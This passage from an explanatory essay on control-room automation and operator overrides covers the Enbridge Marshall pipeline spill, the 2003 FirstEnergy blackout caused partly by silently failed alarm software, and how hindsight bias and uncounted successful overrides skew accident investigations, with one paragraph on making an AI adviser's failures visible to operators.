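Enbridge also told analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid, and barred operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. The ban on overrides would have prevented both restarts from running so long, but it also removes some discretion that operators might need when the procedures don't cover a situation. That is probably a good trade for pipeline shutdowns, because stopping a pipeline, unlike stopping some other processes, is nearly always safe.

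At Enbridge, operators, analysts and supervisors had never trained together. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2017) made team training a legal requirement as part of the pipeline control-room rules described earlier, and *Control Room Management* (Coy, 2017) gives the deadline as January 2018. NTSB had recommended requiring everyone involved in operating decisions to qualify, not only the operators, but PHMSA postponed its wider proposals on staff qualifications.

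The settlement requires a new leak alarm that sounds if 3% of the oil goes missing over 24 hours. But at Line 6B's 2010 flow of 11.9 million gallons a day, a steady leak of up to about 357,000 gallons a day could stay below that threshold. Enbridge can make the alarm more sensitive, but staff would then have to handle more false alarms.

### The 2003 blackout: alarms that stopped without warning

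Operators at Marshall received alarms but explained them away. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, the software that should have warned operators of trouble on the grid stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003. It gave no sign that it had failed, so the operators didn't know they had no alarms. Technicians later restarted the computers that ran the software but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again.

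Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major power lines sagged into trees and switched off. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies phoned to report problems, but the operators had seen no alarms and tended to discount the calls. The regional coordinator that should have provided a second check also had an incomplete view of the grid, because someone there had turned off the automatic runs of an analysis program to fix a problem and forgotten to turn them back on.

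A fourth major line failed shortly before 4:06 p.m., and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to intervene. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

The two governments' joint task force concluded in 2004 that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have prevented the wider blackout. The industry's operating policies gave the operators authority to do this, but they saw no reason to black out part of a city because the grid looked fine to them. They also might not have been able to do it quickly enough. NERC later required FirstEnergy to be able to cut that much demand in the area within ten minutes.

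The task force found that FirstEnergy and the regional coordinator had violated NERC's policies. Those policies were voluntary, so NERC couldn't fine anyone. Congress changed this in 2005, and in 2007 compliance became mandatory and violations became subject to the large fines described earlier. NERC called for operators to get at least five days of emergency training a year. Current rules address the same weakness by giving operators a say over maintenance of their monitoring tools.

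An AI adviser could fail in the same way. If it recommends an action only when it detects a problem, an operator can't tell whether it has found nothing wrong or has crashed. The screen should always show when the software last completed a check and how old its data were. A separate program on a different computer should sound an alarm if the checks stop. Technicians also need to tell the operators about computer trouble, because at FirstEnergy the technicians knew about it before the control room did.

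### Hindsight and the accidents that never happened

The people in Edmonton had seen many alarms with harmless causes, but the alarms at 5:58 p.m. look unmistakable to anyone who knows that the pipe at Marshall had burst. An investigator can reduce this hindsight bias by relying on evidence that people created before they knew the outcome. The NTSB had recordings in which the operator said the pipeline might be leaking, which show that he had doubts at the time. The Babcock & Wilcox memo is good evidence for the same reason, although nobody has counted the equally urgent memos about accidents that never happened.

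Investigators also choose how far back to look. They could stop at the operator who restarted the line, or go on to the analyst, the managers who tolerated breaches of the ten-minute rule and the engineers who left the cracks unrepaired. Their findings about each of these people may all be true, but where they stop affects who appears to be at fault. US law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages from the accident, so its findings on cause don't settle who has to pay.

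The most serious gap is that no one counts successful overrides. If an operator ignores a false reading and keeps a plant running safely, there is usually no public inquiry. Suppose that over ten years operators override their automation 1,000 times, preventing 50 accidents and causing two. Investigators would write two reports, both about harmful overrides. An owner who read only those reports might remove the operators' power to override and end up with 48 more accidents.

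Accident reports can also be biased in the opposite direction, because they omit needless overrides that only waste production, even if operators make them often. The President's Commission acknowledged that it had examined one accident at one plant, not the whole industry.

Owners could fill part of this gap by investigating some successful overrides as thoroughly as they investigate failures. When an operator rejects advice and turns out to be right, an engineer could add the phone recordings to the kind of log described earlier and interview the operator before the shift ends.
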